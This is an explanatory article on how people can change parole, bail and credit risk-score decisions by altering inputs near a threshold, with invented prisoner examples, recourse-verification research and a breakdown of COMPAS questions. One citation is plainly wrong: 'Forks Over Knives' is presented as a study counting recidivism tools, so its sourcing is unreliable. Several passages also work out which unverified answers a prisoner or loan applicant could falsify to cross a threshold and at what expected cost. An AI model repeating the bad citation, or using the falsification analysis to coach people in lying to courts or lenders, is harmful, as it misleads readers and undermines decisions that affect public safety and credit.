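# Manipulating risk scores by choosing inputs near the decision boundary

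## How a risk score turns answers into a decision

A risk score is a number that a model computes from inputs about a person to predict an unwanted outcome, such as a new arrest or a default on a loan. When the score reaches a threshold, the decision changes, for example from "low" to "high" risk. Courts, parole boards, prisons, lenders and child-welfare agencies all use such scores. Manipulating a score means changing an input to change the decision, without changing the risk that the score should predict. A prisoner might do this by denying drug use, and an official might do it by recording a disciplinary problem that never happened. Whether it works depends on how close the person's score already is to the threshold, and on who supplies and who checks the inputs.

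*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) traces predictive models of recidivism, meaning a return to crime after an earlier offence, to the early 1920s. In *Forks Over Knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) put the number of such tools in use worldwide at more than 200. Most still use fairly simple statistics, and many don't need a computer.

### Points, weights and the boundary

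The simplest kind of risk score is a points table. In *The Creation and Validation of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS)*, Latessa, Lemke and colleagues describe how they built several for Ohio's courts and prisons. Most items score 1 point if the risk factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and a few score up to 2. The assessor adds up the points and looks up which category the total falls in. A table in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) predicts recidivism within two years in Broward County, Florida, from only three items: 1 point for being 31 or younger, 1 for four or more earlier misdemeanor charges, and 1 for any charge in the last three years.

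An invented parole score with six inputs makes a more useful example, because it mixes records, answers and opinion.

| Input | Points | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Age under 25 | 3 | Official record |
| Prior arrests | 1 each, up to 5 | Official record |
| Unemployed | 2 | Prisoner's answer |
| Has friends with arrest records | 2 | Prisoner's answer |
| Drug use in the past year | 2 | Prisoner's answer |
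| Disciplinary problems | 2 | Official's rating |

A total of 8 or more, out of a possible 16, is "high risk", and anything lower is "low risk". For example, a 23-year-old prisoner with two prior arrests reports having no job, no friends with arrest records and no recent drug use. The official rates the prisoner as free of disciplinary problems. The total is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is low risk. A third arrest would raise it to 8, which is high risk.

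A statistician would write the same table as a weighted sum:

score = 3a + n + 2u + 2f + 2d + 2r

Here n is the number of arrests, capped at 5, and each of the other letters is 1 if its line applies to the prisoner and 0 if it doesn't. The multipliers are the weights. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) also define a risk score as a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant. They convert the score s into a probability with the logistic formula, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Because risk rises with the score, a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the score. Ustun and Rudin give the example of predicting "yes" at a risk of 60 percent or more, which means a score of about 0.41 or more.

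Points tables are often weighted sums with the weights rounded to whole numbers. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use at bail hearings. According to the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp, quoted by Stanford Law School (2019), its builders ran a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. They took from it an odds ratio for each factor (how many times higher the odds of the outcome are when the factor is present), then rounded to make the scoring easier. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding can spoil a score's calibration, the match between the risk it predicts and the rate at which the outcome occurs, and that the damage is hard to repair afterwards.

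The decision boundary is the set of input combinations at which the model's decision changes. For a weighted sum, it is straight. Among prisoners in the invented system who are 25 or older and have a clean disciplinary rating, only the number of arrests and the number of unfavourable answers still vary. With four or five arrests, two unfavourable answers are enough for "high risk". With two or three arrests, it takes all three. With one arrest or none, even three unfavourable answers leave the total at 7 or below, which is too low for "high risk". On a chart of arrests against unfavourable answers, a sloping line separates the high-risk cases from the rest. Its slope reflects the fact that one unfavourable answer adds as much to the score as two arrests. With all six inputs, the boundary is a flat surface in six dimensions, but working out who can cross it is no harder.

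A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions instead of weights, such as whether a person is under 25, has more than three arrests, or is employed. The branch where a person's record ends gives the category. The boundary between categories is stepped, so an answer that decides the category on one branch may have no effect on another.

### Who supplies the inputs, and who checks them

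A prisoner's age and past arrests are fixed inputs, because nobody can alter them in the weeks before a parole hearing. The other four inputs to the invented score, the three answers and the official's rating, are changeable, because the subject or an official can alter them by acting or reporting differently. An input is verified if somebody checks it against a source that the person who supplied it doesn't control. In the invented system, nobody checks the answers or the rating.

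People can still change an input that is verified. For example, if a parole officer calls the employer to check, a prisoner can no longer make up a job but can still get a real one.

Corrections departments usually sort inputs differently, into "static" and "dynamic" factors. The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines* list employment history as static, because past jobs don't change, and current age as dynamic, because people get older. Yet employment history can be easier to manipulate than age, because a prisoner can't change a date of birth but can change an account of past jobs wherever the person filling in the form takes the prisoner's word for it.

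Real tools differ greatly in how much they rely on anyone's word, and the Public Safety Assessment is at the low end. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists its nine factors, which all concern the defendant's age, charges, convictions, sentences or missed court dates. The defendant answers no questions. In Utah, the calculation happens automatically at booking, according to the Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*.

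The pretrial tool in the Judicial Conference of Indiana's *Indiana Risk Assessment System* (2010) is closer to the invented score. It has seven items and a range of 0 to 9, and an assessor completes it in a face-to-face interview of 10 to 15 minutes. Three items cover criminal history (age at first arrest, recent warrants for failure to appear in court, and earlier time in jail) and are worth 4 points in total. The other 5 points come from employment, housing and drug use. The form has a "Verified" column, but assessors may score unverified items, and under the guide they should accept the defendant's information unless official files or employment records directly refute it. One item can depend on the defendant's own rating, from 1 to 5, of how far drugs have caused problems in the last six months. A rating of 3 adds no points, while a rating of 4 adds one.

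So more than half of the available points can depend on what the defendant says. The tool rates scores up to 2 as "low" and scores of 6 or more as "high". The guide does protect against one type of false claim. If a defendant claims to be self-employed and the assessor can't confirm it in time, the assessor must score the defendant as unemployed, which adds 2 points. This rule also penalises honest self-employed defendants who have no paperwork.

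A question can be vague enough that either answer could be honest. Greene and colleagues describe a questionnaire for parolees in Pennsylvania that includes a yes-or-no question about whether the person has ever had a drug or alcohol problem but does not define "problem". They add that both respondents and the people who collect self-reports can deliberately manipulate them.

The remaining source of inputs is an official's own judgment or report. The Texas guidelines count prison disciplinary conduct and current custody level, both of which depend on what prison staff write down. Someone else can change such an input, even though it can look like a fixed record to the prisoner.

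### What follows from a category

At a bail hearing, the court uses a local matrix that matches scores to conditions of release. Each court system must first draw up its own matrix, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, and judges then weigh the result with everything else they know. At sentencing, the judge may see a score in the pre-sentence report. After sentencing, corrections departments use scores to decide how closely to supervise people and which programmes to offer them first, as the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) explains for COMPAS, a commercial questionnaire-based tool. Lenders score applicants for the risk of default. In child welfare, Greene and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania tool that predicts abuse partly from families' contact with public services, so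 it has far more inputs about poor families than about rich ones.

Each of these uses has to divide a range of scores into a few treatments, so two people who are almost alike can be treated differently. The bail score, for example, has a separate scale for violence that produces a flag at 4 points but not at 3. A person arrested for a violent offence (2 points) with another charge pending (1 point) has 3 points and no flag. One earlier conviction, even for a misdemeanor, would add a fourth point and produce the flag.

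In Texas, a single risk point can change a man's parole guideline score by two. The parole board combines a risk level with the seriousness of the offence to get a guideline score from 1, the poorest prospect of success, to 7, the best. A man with 6 risk points is "moderate" and a man with 7 is "high". If both committed an offence of moderate severity, the first gets a guideline score of 5 and the second gets a 3. No man with an offence of that severity can get a 4. A woman with 7 points would still be "moderate", because the board uses separate scales for men and women.

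The Ohio figures give some idea of the gap in actual risk at such a cut. Among men on community supervision, Latessa and colleagues found new arrests within about a year for 34 percent of those in the moderate category (15 to 23 points) and 59 percent of those in the high category (24 to 33 points). These rates are averages over bands nine and ten points wide, so the 25-percentage-point difference between them is not the difference in risk between a score of 23 and a score of 24. If risk rises steadily with the score, one extra point adds about two and a half percentage points. A man who scores 24 gets the treatment designed for the average member of the high category, although he has more in common with a man who scores 23.

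The evidence doesn't determine where the cutoffs between risk categories should go. Greene and colleagues report that the cutoffs usually have no basis in law or theory, and that agencies often adjust them afterwards until the share of people in each category looks about right, since a tool that labels 90 percent of a caseload "high risk" would be useless for deciding whom to supervise. Cutoffs therefore differ between tools. In *State v. Gordon*, a 2018 case from Iowa, one tool with three categories rated a man "high-risk" for another sexual offence, while another with five categories rated him "average risk".

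Officials can usually depart from the category. Texas parole panels may vote outside the guidelines, and the board says that the guideline score creates no presumption for or against release. How much this softens the threshold depends on how often officials use this freedom. In some systems, though, the category itself carries legal consequences, most clearly in American federal prisons, which score prisoners with a tool called PATTERN. GAO, Congress's audit office, was still describing version 1.3 of the tool in January 2026. Prisoners who take part in approved programmes earn credits towards an earlier transfer out of prison. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules, those rated minimum or low risk over two assessments in a row earn five extra days of credit for every thirty days of programmes. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, people rated minimum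 or low can have their credits applied to early supervised release, while people rated medium or high need their warden's approval. The warden must first find, among other things, that they would not be a danger to society.

On the score sheet published by NACDL, the association of American criminal defence lawyers, the low category for men ends at 39 points on the general scale and medium begins at 40. A second scale covers violence, and the higher of the two ratings counts. Suppose staff find a man with 39 points and a clean record in prison guilty of one minor infraction. He gains 1 point for the report and 3 more for having gone less than three months without one, so he is now medium risk with 43 points. After a year without another report, he loses the 3 points. The first report still counts for up to ten years, so if nothing else has changed, he has 40 points and is still medium risk.

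## Which answers can move a person across the decision boundary

A record is manipulable if somebody can turn it into a record on the other side of the decision boundary, without changing the person's actual risk, and gains more from the new decision than the change costs. The exact version needs some notation. Write x for the record as it stands, f(x) for the model's decision on it, and R(x) for its reachable set, meaning all the records that permitted changes could turn it into. "Permitted" only means that the analyst allows the change in the calculation, for example because it would get past the agency's checks. It doesn't mean lawful. The record is manipulable if R(x) contains some record x′ for which

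f(x′) ≠ f(x) and c(x, x′) < β

Here β is the value of the new decision to whoever makes the change, and c(x, x′) is the downside of the change for them, including the risk of getting caught.

Strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects change their inputs, at a cost, in response to the rule, starts from the same comparison. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person reports the record z that maximises βf(z) − c(x, z), where f(z) is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one. A person then has no reason to change anything if they already have the favourable decision, or if every change that would secure it has a cost above β.

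### Four prisoners

In the invented parole score, 8 points or more is high risk. The only inputs that can change are the prisoner's answers about work, friends and drugs, and the official's disciplinary rating. Each is worth 2 points.

| Prisoner | Record | Score | Lowest score the prisoner's answers can produce | Score with a bad disciplinary rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 25, two arrests, unemployed, friends with arrest records | 9 | 5 | 11 |
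| B | Under 25, five arrests, nothing else | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| C | Over 25, four arrests, friends with arrest records | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| D | Under 25, two arrests, every other item | 13 | 7 | 13 (already has one) |

A scores 9 points, which is high risk. Denying either the unemployment or the friends lowers the total to 7, which is low risk, so one false answer is enough to change A's classification.

B has only 8 points and would be low risk with one fewer. But all 8 come from age and arrests, so B has nothing to deny. D has 13 points, the most of the four, and gets down to 7 by denying the unemployment, the friends and the drug use.

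C is already low risk and has no reason to lie. An official who records disciplinary problems moves C from 6 to 8, which is high risk. C could still guard against this by denying having the friends, because the official's rating would then raise the total only to 6.

So closeness to the boundary is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. B is the closest of the three high-risk prisoners but can't cross, while D can cross despite being the furthest away. Whether a person can cross depends on the threshold and on how many of their points come from inputs that somebody can change. A prisoner acting alone can cross if 7 or fewer points remain after removing every point that comes from the prisoner's own answers. If the parole board started high risk at 7 points instead of 8, D could no longer cross, but A could still get to 5 by denying both items.

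The invented score's six inputs allow only 192 different records, few enough to check them all. Of these, 107 are high risk. In 75 of the 107, the prisoner could get to low risk by changing answers alone, while the other 32, like B's, would stay high risk. Of the low-risk records, 55 have a clean disciplinary rating, and one bad rating would make 25 of those high risk. These are counts of possible records, not of prisoners, and a real prison would hold many people with some of these records and none with others.

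### The conditions

Several things have to be true at once before a prisoner like A can cross, and taking away any one of them prevents it.

1. A must be able to change the input. Age and arrests are fixed and account for 5 of A's 9 points. If the facts about work and friends also came from fixed records, A would stay at 9.
2. The model must give the input some weight. If the interviewer also asks about schooling but the table has no points for it, a false answer about schooling changes nothing.
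3. The input must be unverified. A phone call to the employer would expose an invented job. A could still deny the friends, though, so the prison would have to check both answers to stop A.
4. The changes must be large enough together. A prisoner under 25 with five arrests and no job has 10 points. Falsely claiming a job brings the total to 8, which is still high risk.
5. A must know, or guess, which answers count. It's easy to guess that drug use counts against a prisoner. A prisoner who doesn't realise that the question about friends affects the score has no reason to lie about it.
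6. The lie must be worth its cost. Suppose that a low-risk rating means getting out a year earlier, and that a lie that comes to light means three extra years inside. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the expected cost is a year and a half, which is more than the gain. If it is one in ten, the expected cost is less than four months.

An official who wants C rated high risk may find all of this easier, because the official writes the rating, probably knows the points table, and risks little if nobody reviews the entry.

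### Distance to the boundary

For a model that is a weighted sum, there is a standard formula for how far a record lies from the boundary. If the decision changes where w·x + b = 0, the distance is

|w·x + b| / ||w||

Here w·x is the weighted sum, b is a constant that sets the threshold, and ||w|| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives this distance as a "certified radius", within which no change to the inputs can alter the decision. Researchers compute such radii to rule out adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong output. According to *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the radius of a linear model stays the same if the model adds random noise to the inputs and returns the most common decision.

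In the invented score, the weights are 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so ||w|| is √26, or about 5.1. With the boundary halfway between 7 and 8 points, B's distance from it is 0.5 / 5.1, or about 0.10. The distance is 0.29 for A and C, and 1.08 for D. By this formula, B is the most exposed and D the safest, although B can't cross the boundary and D can.

The formula allows every input to change by any amount in any direction. A's shortest route to the boundary is to have 0.06 fewer arrests, be 0.17 less "under 25", and lower each of the other four inputs by 0.12, including the two that are already at zero. Nobody can make these changes. Allowing only the three answers to change shrinks the divisor to √12, or about 3.5, but B still comes out closest, at 0.14, because the formula doesn't account for B's answers already being as low as they can go.

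*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proves that everyone can cross a linear model's decision boundary by changing even one input, provided inputs can grow or shrink without limit. When all inputs have limits, a single input that can't be changed may be enough to prevent some people from crossing. Yes-or-no answers have the tightest limits, since they can only be 0 or 1.

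The distance can still rule out some changes. Changing one yes-or-no answer moves a record by exactly 1, so no single answer can move D, whose distance is 1.08, across the boundary. Denying one item, for example, leaves D with 11 points. The distances for A, B and C are well below 1, so the formula can't rule out any single-answer change for them.

### The cheapest crossing

Someone who wants to cross the boundary cares about effort more than distance. Suppose that changing input i by one unit takes αᵢ units of effort and moves the score by wᵢ. Closing a gap of g points with that input alone then takes g × αᵢ / wᵢ units of effort. The easiest input to use is therefore the one with the largest score change per unit of effort, wᵢ / αᵢ.

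For example, a loan applicant might be 6 points short of approval. Overstating income by $1,000 adds 2 points and carries 1 unit of trouble and risk. Overstating the time at the current address by a year adds 3 points but carries 3 units, because old bills could expose the lie. Income gives 2 points per unit and the address gives 1, even though a year at the address adds more points than $1,000 of income. The applicant can reach approval with the least trouble and risk by overstating income by $3,000, which carries 3 units.

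Shrivastava and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern when costs add up in proportion to the changes and each input can move far enough. People who cross use only the most cost-effective input, and they go exactly as far as the boundary. Only people within a certain band of the threshold move at all, and its width is

S = β × max(wᵢ / αᵢ)

If the loan is worth 5 units to each applicant, the band is 10 points wide. An applicant who is 10 points short can just about justify the lie, and one who is 11 points short can't. Higher stakes widen the band. In this setting closeness does decide who crosses, because everyone faces the same costs and nobody runs out of things to change. Neither holds for the four prisoners. (In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, the change can also improve the real outcome, as when an applicant earns a qualification, and in that case it isn't manipulation.)

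Yes-or-no answers break the simple rule, because nobody can move "exactly as far as the boundary" by denying part of a drug habit. Suppose a prisoner needs to lose 2 points. Denying one item would remove 3 points at a cost of 3, and denying another would remove 2 points at a cost of 2.5. The 3-point item has the better ratio, but the 2-point item is enough and costs less. The only safe method is to compare combinations:

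minimise the total cost of the changed answers, subject to their total points being at least the gap

With three answers there are 2³ = 8 combinations, which anybody can check by hand. With thirty there are more than a billion.

Ustun and colleagues solve this problem with an integer programming solver, a program that finds the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers. For each input, the user lists the possible values and how difficult it would be to change to each one. A fixed input has only its present value on the list. The list for education leaves out lower levels, since people don't lose degrees. The solver picks one value per input so that the total crosses the boundary with the least difficulty. In their experiments, it took less than a tenth of a second per person to find the easiest crossing or prove that there is none. Many other methods can't prove this, so a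 crossing may exist even when they don't find one.

### Trees and black boxes

A single decision tree is easy to search because each branch that ends in "low risk" is a short list of requirements. The analyst discards the branches that would mean changing a fixed input, adds up the effort of meeting the requirements of each remaining branch, and picks the one that requires the least effort.

Suppose a decision tree rates people under 25 as low risk if they have a job and no more than three arrests, and as high risk otherwise. A, with two arrests, can cross into low risk by claiming a job. Denying the friends no longer helps, because this tree doesn't include friends. B, with five arrests, is rated high risk whatever B says about work.

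Many modern models combine hundreds of trees. A random forest averages the results of trees built on different samples of the data, while XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A solver that searches such a model directly has to consider combinations of branches, one from each tree, and these soon become too numerous to handle. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prediction without Preclusion* that the solver would have to handle the model's whole boundary and the rules about permitted changes at the same time.

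Their own method first builds the reachable set without looking at the model. A solver finds the smallest permitted change to a person's record, adds the resulting record to a list, forbids that change and looks for the next smallest, until none is left. Splitting the inputs into groups that can change independently greatly reduces the number of searches. For example, three groups with ten options each need 30 searches instead of 1,000. The analyst then runs every record on the list through the model. If any of them gets the favourable decision, the person can cross the decision boundary. If none does, the person can't cross, provided the list is complete; otherwise the method gives no verdict. The method needs only the model's decisions on these records, so it works on a black box, a model whose inner workings the analyst can't see. The analyst can reuse the same list for any number of models.

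A complete list is impossible when an input such as income can take any value. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, draw random records from the reachable set instead and estimate what share of them would get a different decision. If none of n random records crosses, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that the share is below τ, provided that

n > log 0.05 / log(1 − τ)

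It takes 29 records to rule out a share of 10 percent and 299 to rule out 1 percent. Cheon and colleagues tried this on a German credit dataset small enough for them to count the true shares. With 30 records per person, the estimates were off by 4.4 percent on average, and the test detected 88 percent of the decisions that hardly ever changed.

Random sampling is weaker evidence against manipulation than it seems, because people who manipulate a score don't choose their answers at random. D could give eight sets of answers, and only one leads to low risk. If there were ten such questions and D had to deny everything to be rated low risk, only one set in 1,024 would work. A random sample of 299 sets would miss it about three times in four, but a prisoner who denied everything would give exactly that set.

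### Flip sets

A flip set is a smallest group of input changes that reverses the decision about a person. Person A has two flip sets, "deny the unemployment" and "deny the friends". D, acting alone, has only one, which consists of changes to all three answers. B has none. If the official makes the changes, C has a flip set that consists of changing the disciplinary rating.

Ustun and colleagues introduced the idea, although they use "flipset" for the whole list of options open to a person. Their solver finds the easiest way to cross the boundary, rules out that combination of inputs, and searches again until it has enough options or none are left. They tested it on three sets of credit records and measured the difficulty of crossing by how far a person must move up or down the population on at least one input. A difficulty of 0.20 means every way across requires shifting some input by at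 least 20 percentiles.

In a dataset of 30,000 credit card holders, one person refused credit by the most accurate model could have been approved by making a most recent payment of $790 instead of nothing, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance. Ustun and colleagues then trained a series of models with an increasingly strong penalty on the number of inputs used. The error rate barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one model to another. But the median difficulty of crossing the decision boundary rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people could no longer cross at all. The researchers traced this to an input recording whether the person had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. Replacing "ever" with "recently" would give these people a way to cross.

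A second test used records of 150,000 borrowers to train one model on a sample of all ages and another on the same sample without anyone under 35. Both models approved the same share of applicants. For young adults, the median difficulty was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The changes listed for one 28-year-old under the all-ages model include going from 11 open credit lines and loans to 12, and using 36.63 percent of the available credit instead of 35.89 percent. Borrowing slightly more is unlikely to make anyone a safer customer, so crossing the boundary this way changes the decision but probably not the risk.

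The third dataset has 1,000 German loan applicants. The model didn't use sex as an input, but the difficulty of crossing the decision boundary still differed between men and women with similar predicted risk. Several of the listed options combined getting a telephone with asking for a smaller or shorter loan.

### Checking that nobody can cross

Kothari and colleagues' test, recourse verification, checks whether a person has recourse, which is the ability to change an unfavourable decision by changing inputs within their control. They applied it to three credit datasets and three types of model, allowing every change that wasn't plainly impossible. The table shows the share of refused applicants who could not get approved through any permitted change.

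| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (FICO) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (Kaggle) | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model is consistently the most rigid. The random forest left the most people stuck in two of the datasets and almost nobody in the third. On the home equity data, it was about as accurate as XGBoost but left many more people stuck. The reachable sets were the same for every model, so the differences come entirely from where each model's boundary lies.

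The results also depend heavily on accurate rules about which changes are permitted. On the home equity data, Kothari and colleagues ran the solver of Ustun and colleagues with only simple rules, such as requiring whole numbers and allowing some inputs only to rise. About 99 percent of refused applicants then appeared able to cross the boundary under logistic regression, but the true figure was 78 percent. Many of the suggested crossings were impossible because they ignored links between inputs. For example, an applicant can't have three loans with a balance and only two loans in total. Lenders can also use such links to catch careless liars, because they can spot contradictory answers on a form without calling the bank.

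A designer also can't always stop people from crossing the decision boundary while keeping the model accurate. Kothari and colleagues prove that a person can cross it if the model makes few enough mistakes about the people whose records that person could reach. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who did not reoffend, and A could match the records of 150 of them by changing answers. Any model that wrongly rates fewer than 150 of the 1,000 as high risk must rate at least one of those 150 as low risk, and A can copy that person's answers.

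In recidivism scoring, Ustun and colleagues argue that defendants should at least be able to change a prediction by "clearing their criminal history", since otherwise the model predicts that some of them will reoffend because of their age alone. Nobody can erase an arrest, so this is only a test of the model. Cheon and colleagues applied the test to the records of 29,400 people from New York State, labelled by whether each person was rearrested within three years of release. They let arrest counts fall to zero and participation in programmes rise, and kept personal characteristics and sentences fixed. Of the defendants the model predicted would reoffend, 17.3 percent would have got the same prediction with a clean record.

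A score in use in Pennsylvania has the same problem. It has 37 yes-or-no inputs, and fewer than 5 points means low risk. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) searched it for groups of people who could never be rated low risk, even if every input except age and sex could change. They found two, and give "Age 21-25 and Male" as an example of the kind of rule that describes such a group. According to Cheon and colleagues, men under 21 can never be rated low risk either, even with no arrests, whereas B needed five arrests to get stuck.

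Lawless and colleagues needed only the published points table for this, not data about real defendants. Searching whole groups can also reveal crossings that a check of existing people would miss. In a test on 20 groups of Twitter accounts, a check of the accounts in the training data suggested that nobody could cross in five of the groups, but the full search confirmed this for only one of them. The method took less than five seconds per group on average, but it works only for linear models. They expect that large collections of decision trees would need new methods.

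### Recourse and manipulation

All these methods find opportunities for manipulation as readily as opportunities for recourse. Whether A gets a job and reports it or invents one, the employment answer changes and the score falls to 7. The model receives the same record in both cases, so no calculation on the record alone can distinguish them.

Kothari and colleagues describe using the test to check for both recourse and manipulation. A lender that wants to avoid shutting people out runs it on refused applicants and worries if no permitted change would get them approved. A platform trying to catch automated accounts runs it on the accounts it has flagged, where the concern is that a permitted change would let them escape the flag. Both can use the same program, but they need different lists of permitted changes. The list should contain changes people can really make when the analyst is checking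 for recourse, and changes they could report without being caught when the concern is manipulation.

Each list includes changes that the other doesn't. If the parole officer calls employers, a change from unemployed to employed belongs only on the first list, while a denial of last year's drug use belongs only on the second. Ustun and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to measure the incentives a credit score creates. The analyst first finds the easiest way to cross the boundary by changing only inputs that affect repayment, such as income, and then also allows changes to inputs that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. If crossing becomes much easier, the model rewards manipulation. They also warn that giving borrowers flip sets can do harm, because a borrower who gets a loan without becoming better able to repay it may default.

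Mistakes in the list of permitted changes can hide most of the exposure. Cheon and colleagues trained hundreds of models to tell automated Twitter accounts from human ones, and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The most accurate model scored 0.763, but 60 percent of its decisions were open to manipulation. They then chose a model using a simplified reachable set that approximated the links between inputs. By that check, none of its decisions were open to manipulation, but with the exact links, 57.1 percent were. When they chose with the exact reachable set instead, the model scored 0.727 and 9.9 percent of its decisions were exposed. Using only inputs that the account holder couldn't change removed the exposure, but accuracy fell to 0.570.

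In Cheon and colleagues' recidivism test, two inputs, age at release and whether the person was a drug abuser, were mainly responsible for trapping defendants in a prediction of reoffending. The researchers treated both as fixed, which is reasonable when the question is whether a clean criminal record would help. But if a prison fills in the drug question by asking the prisoner, as in the invented score, some of the people who appear trapped could change their prediction by saying no.

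## Recidivism scores and the questionnaire behind them

Criminal justice agencies across the United States use a recidivism score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998. Like the invented parole score, COMPAS combines records, answers and opinions, but it uses many more questions. The company sells COMPAS but keeps the weights secret, so defendants and researchers can't draw its decision boundary exactly.

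The software computes a raw score and converts it to a decile from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a reference sample of other offenders. In the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), deciles 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For general recidivism, raw scores in a norm group of 7,381 people run from −2.84 to 1.87. Medium begins just above −0.4 and high just above 0.2, so the medium category covers only about an eighth of the range but holds roughly three in ten people. Many people are therefore a small change in raw score away from one of the two thresholds.

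The agency chooses the norm group. Switching to a different one can move a person into another category although no answer has changed.

### Who answers the questions

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say the questionnaire has up to 137 items. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions scale by scale. An official uses records to answer some of them, such as how many times the person has been arrested or has violated parole. The person under assessment answers others, about work, school, drugs, friends, money and boredom. A few ask for the official's impression, such as whether the person is a suspected or admitted gang member, "based on the screener's observations".

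The answers go into about forty scales. Most are needs scales, which describe problems such as debt or loneliness so that staff can plan treatment and supervision. Only a few are risk scales. Two of those predict recidivism, one for any new offence and the other for violence.

### 137 questions or six inputs

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the COMPAS risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 questions are needs factors, which the risk model doesn't use. The company was responding to a January 2018 article in *Science Advances* that described the risk model as using all 137, as critics of COMPAS often do.

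The two sides are counting different things. The company's guide gives this equation for the violence score, in which each w is a secret weight:

score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(work and education) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

Three of the equation's five terms are scales, which combine nine questions on violence, twelve on work and education, and five on noncompliance (failures on probation or parole). Those 26 questions and the two ages make 28 inputs, the same as the number of items the guide gives for the violence score. equivant doesn't list its six inputs, but it presumably counts a whole scale as one. Rudin and colleagues had written that COMPAS uses up to 137 variables. In their reply to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they accept that the violence score depends on at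 most 26 of them.

The number of answers that can affect a score matters most to anyone who wants to change it. For the violence score, that number is 26, far fewer than the critics suggest but more than equivant's "six inputs" implies.

| Scale | Questions | Main source | In the general score? | In the violence score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | Records | Yes | No |
| History of violence | 9 | Records | No | Yes |
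| History of noncompliance | 5 | Records | No | Yes |
| Work and education | 12 | The person's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Substance abuse | 10 | The person's answers | Yes | No |
| Criminal associates | 7 | The person's answers, official's impression | Unclear | No |
| Criminal thinking | 10 | The person's answers | No | No |

Northpointe's documents are inconsistent about whether the criminal associates scale counts toward the general score. The company names criminal associates as a main factor in that score, but leaves the scale out of the list of items directly below. A defendant who read both passages still wouldn't know whether a question about friends' arrests counts.

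The two scores differ in how much they rely on the person's own answers. Of the 26 questions behind the violence score, 14 concern the person's record and 12 concern work and school. Of the 26 behind the general score, only four concern past arrests and sentences, and one of the drug questions uses the current charges, so the person answers up to 21. Agencies can check some of these answers against school or employment records. The number of questions also doesn't measure their influence, since four heavily weighted questions about arrests could outweigh the other 22.

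### Provocative questions and dull ones

The criminal thinking scale asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with ten statements, including "A hungry person has a right to steal." Neither recidivism score includes this scale, so a defendant gains nothing on either score by lying here, even though it may seem that an honest answer could keep somebody in prison.

The answer can still affect which courses a person is given and how closely they are supervised. Northpointe advises that a criminal thinking score of 7 or more may call for a course on changing the person's thinking, and that a high score may be a reason for close supervision.

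The questions that do count are much more ordinary. They cover whether the person finished high school, what grades they usually got, whether they have a job and how much they worked in the last 12 months. Some ask for an opinion that no record can contradict, such as how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage compared with other people.

One false claim can also change several answers. Somebody who invents a job will probably also claim to have worked for most of the past year and to be able to verify the employer. Near the middle of the work and education scale, one point corresponds to about one decile in the company's norm group. If each of the three answers changes the score by one point, the invented job lowers a score of 19 to 16, which moves the person from the sixth decile to the third. The effect on the violence score depends on w₄, which is secret.

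The company's own figures suggest why the score includes questions about work and education. In a sample of 6,485 California prisoners close to release, each extra decile on work and education went with an 11 percent higher rate of return to prison for breaking parole rules, compared with 6 percent for criminal thinking. Breaking parole rules isn't the same as committing a new crime, so this only indirectly supports using the questions to predict recidivism.

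The drug questions give people an incentive to hide an addiction. People score higher on the substance abuse scale if they have been in treatment, and Northpointe also lists questions about whether they would benefit from treatment. If "yes" counts as a sign of a problem, a person who admits an addiction and asks for help will get a higher general score than an equally addicted person who denies it.

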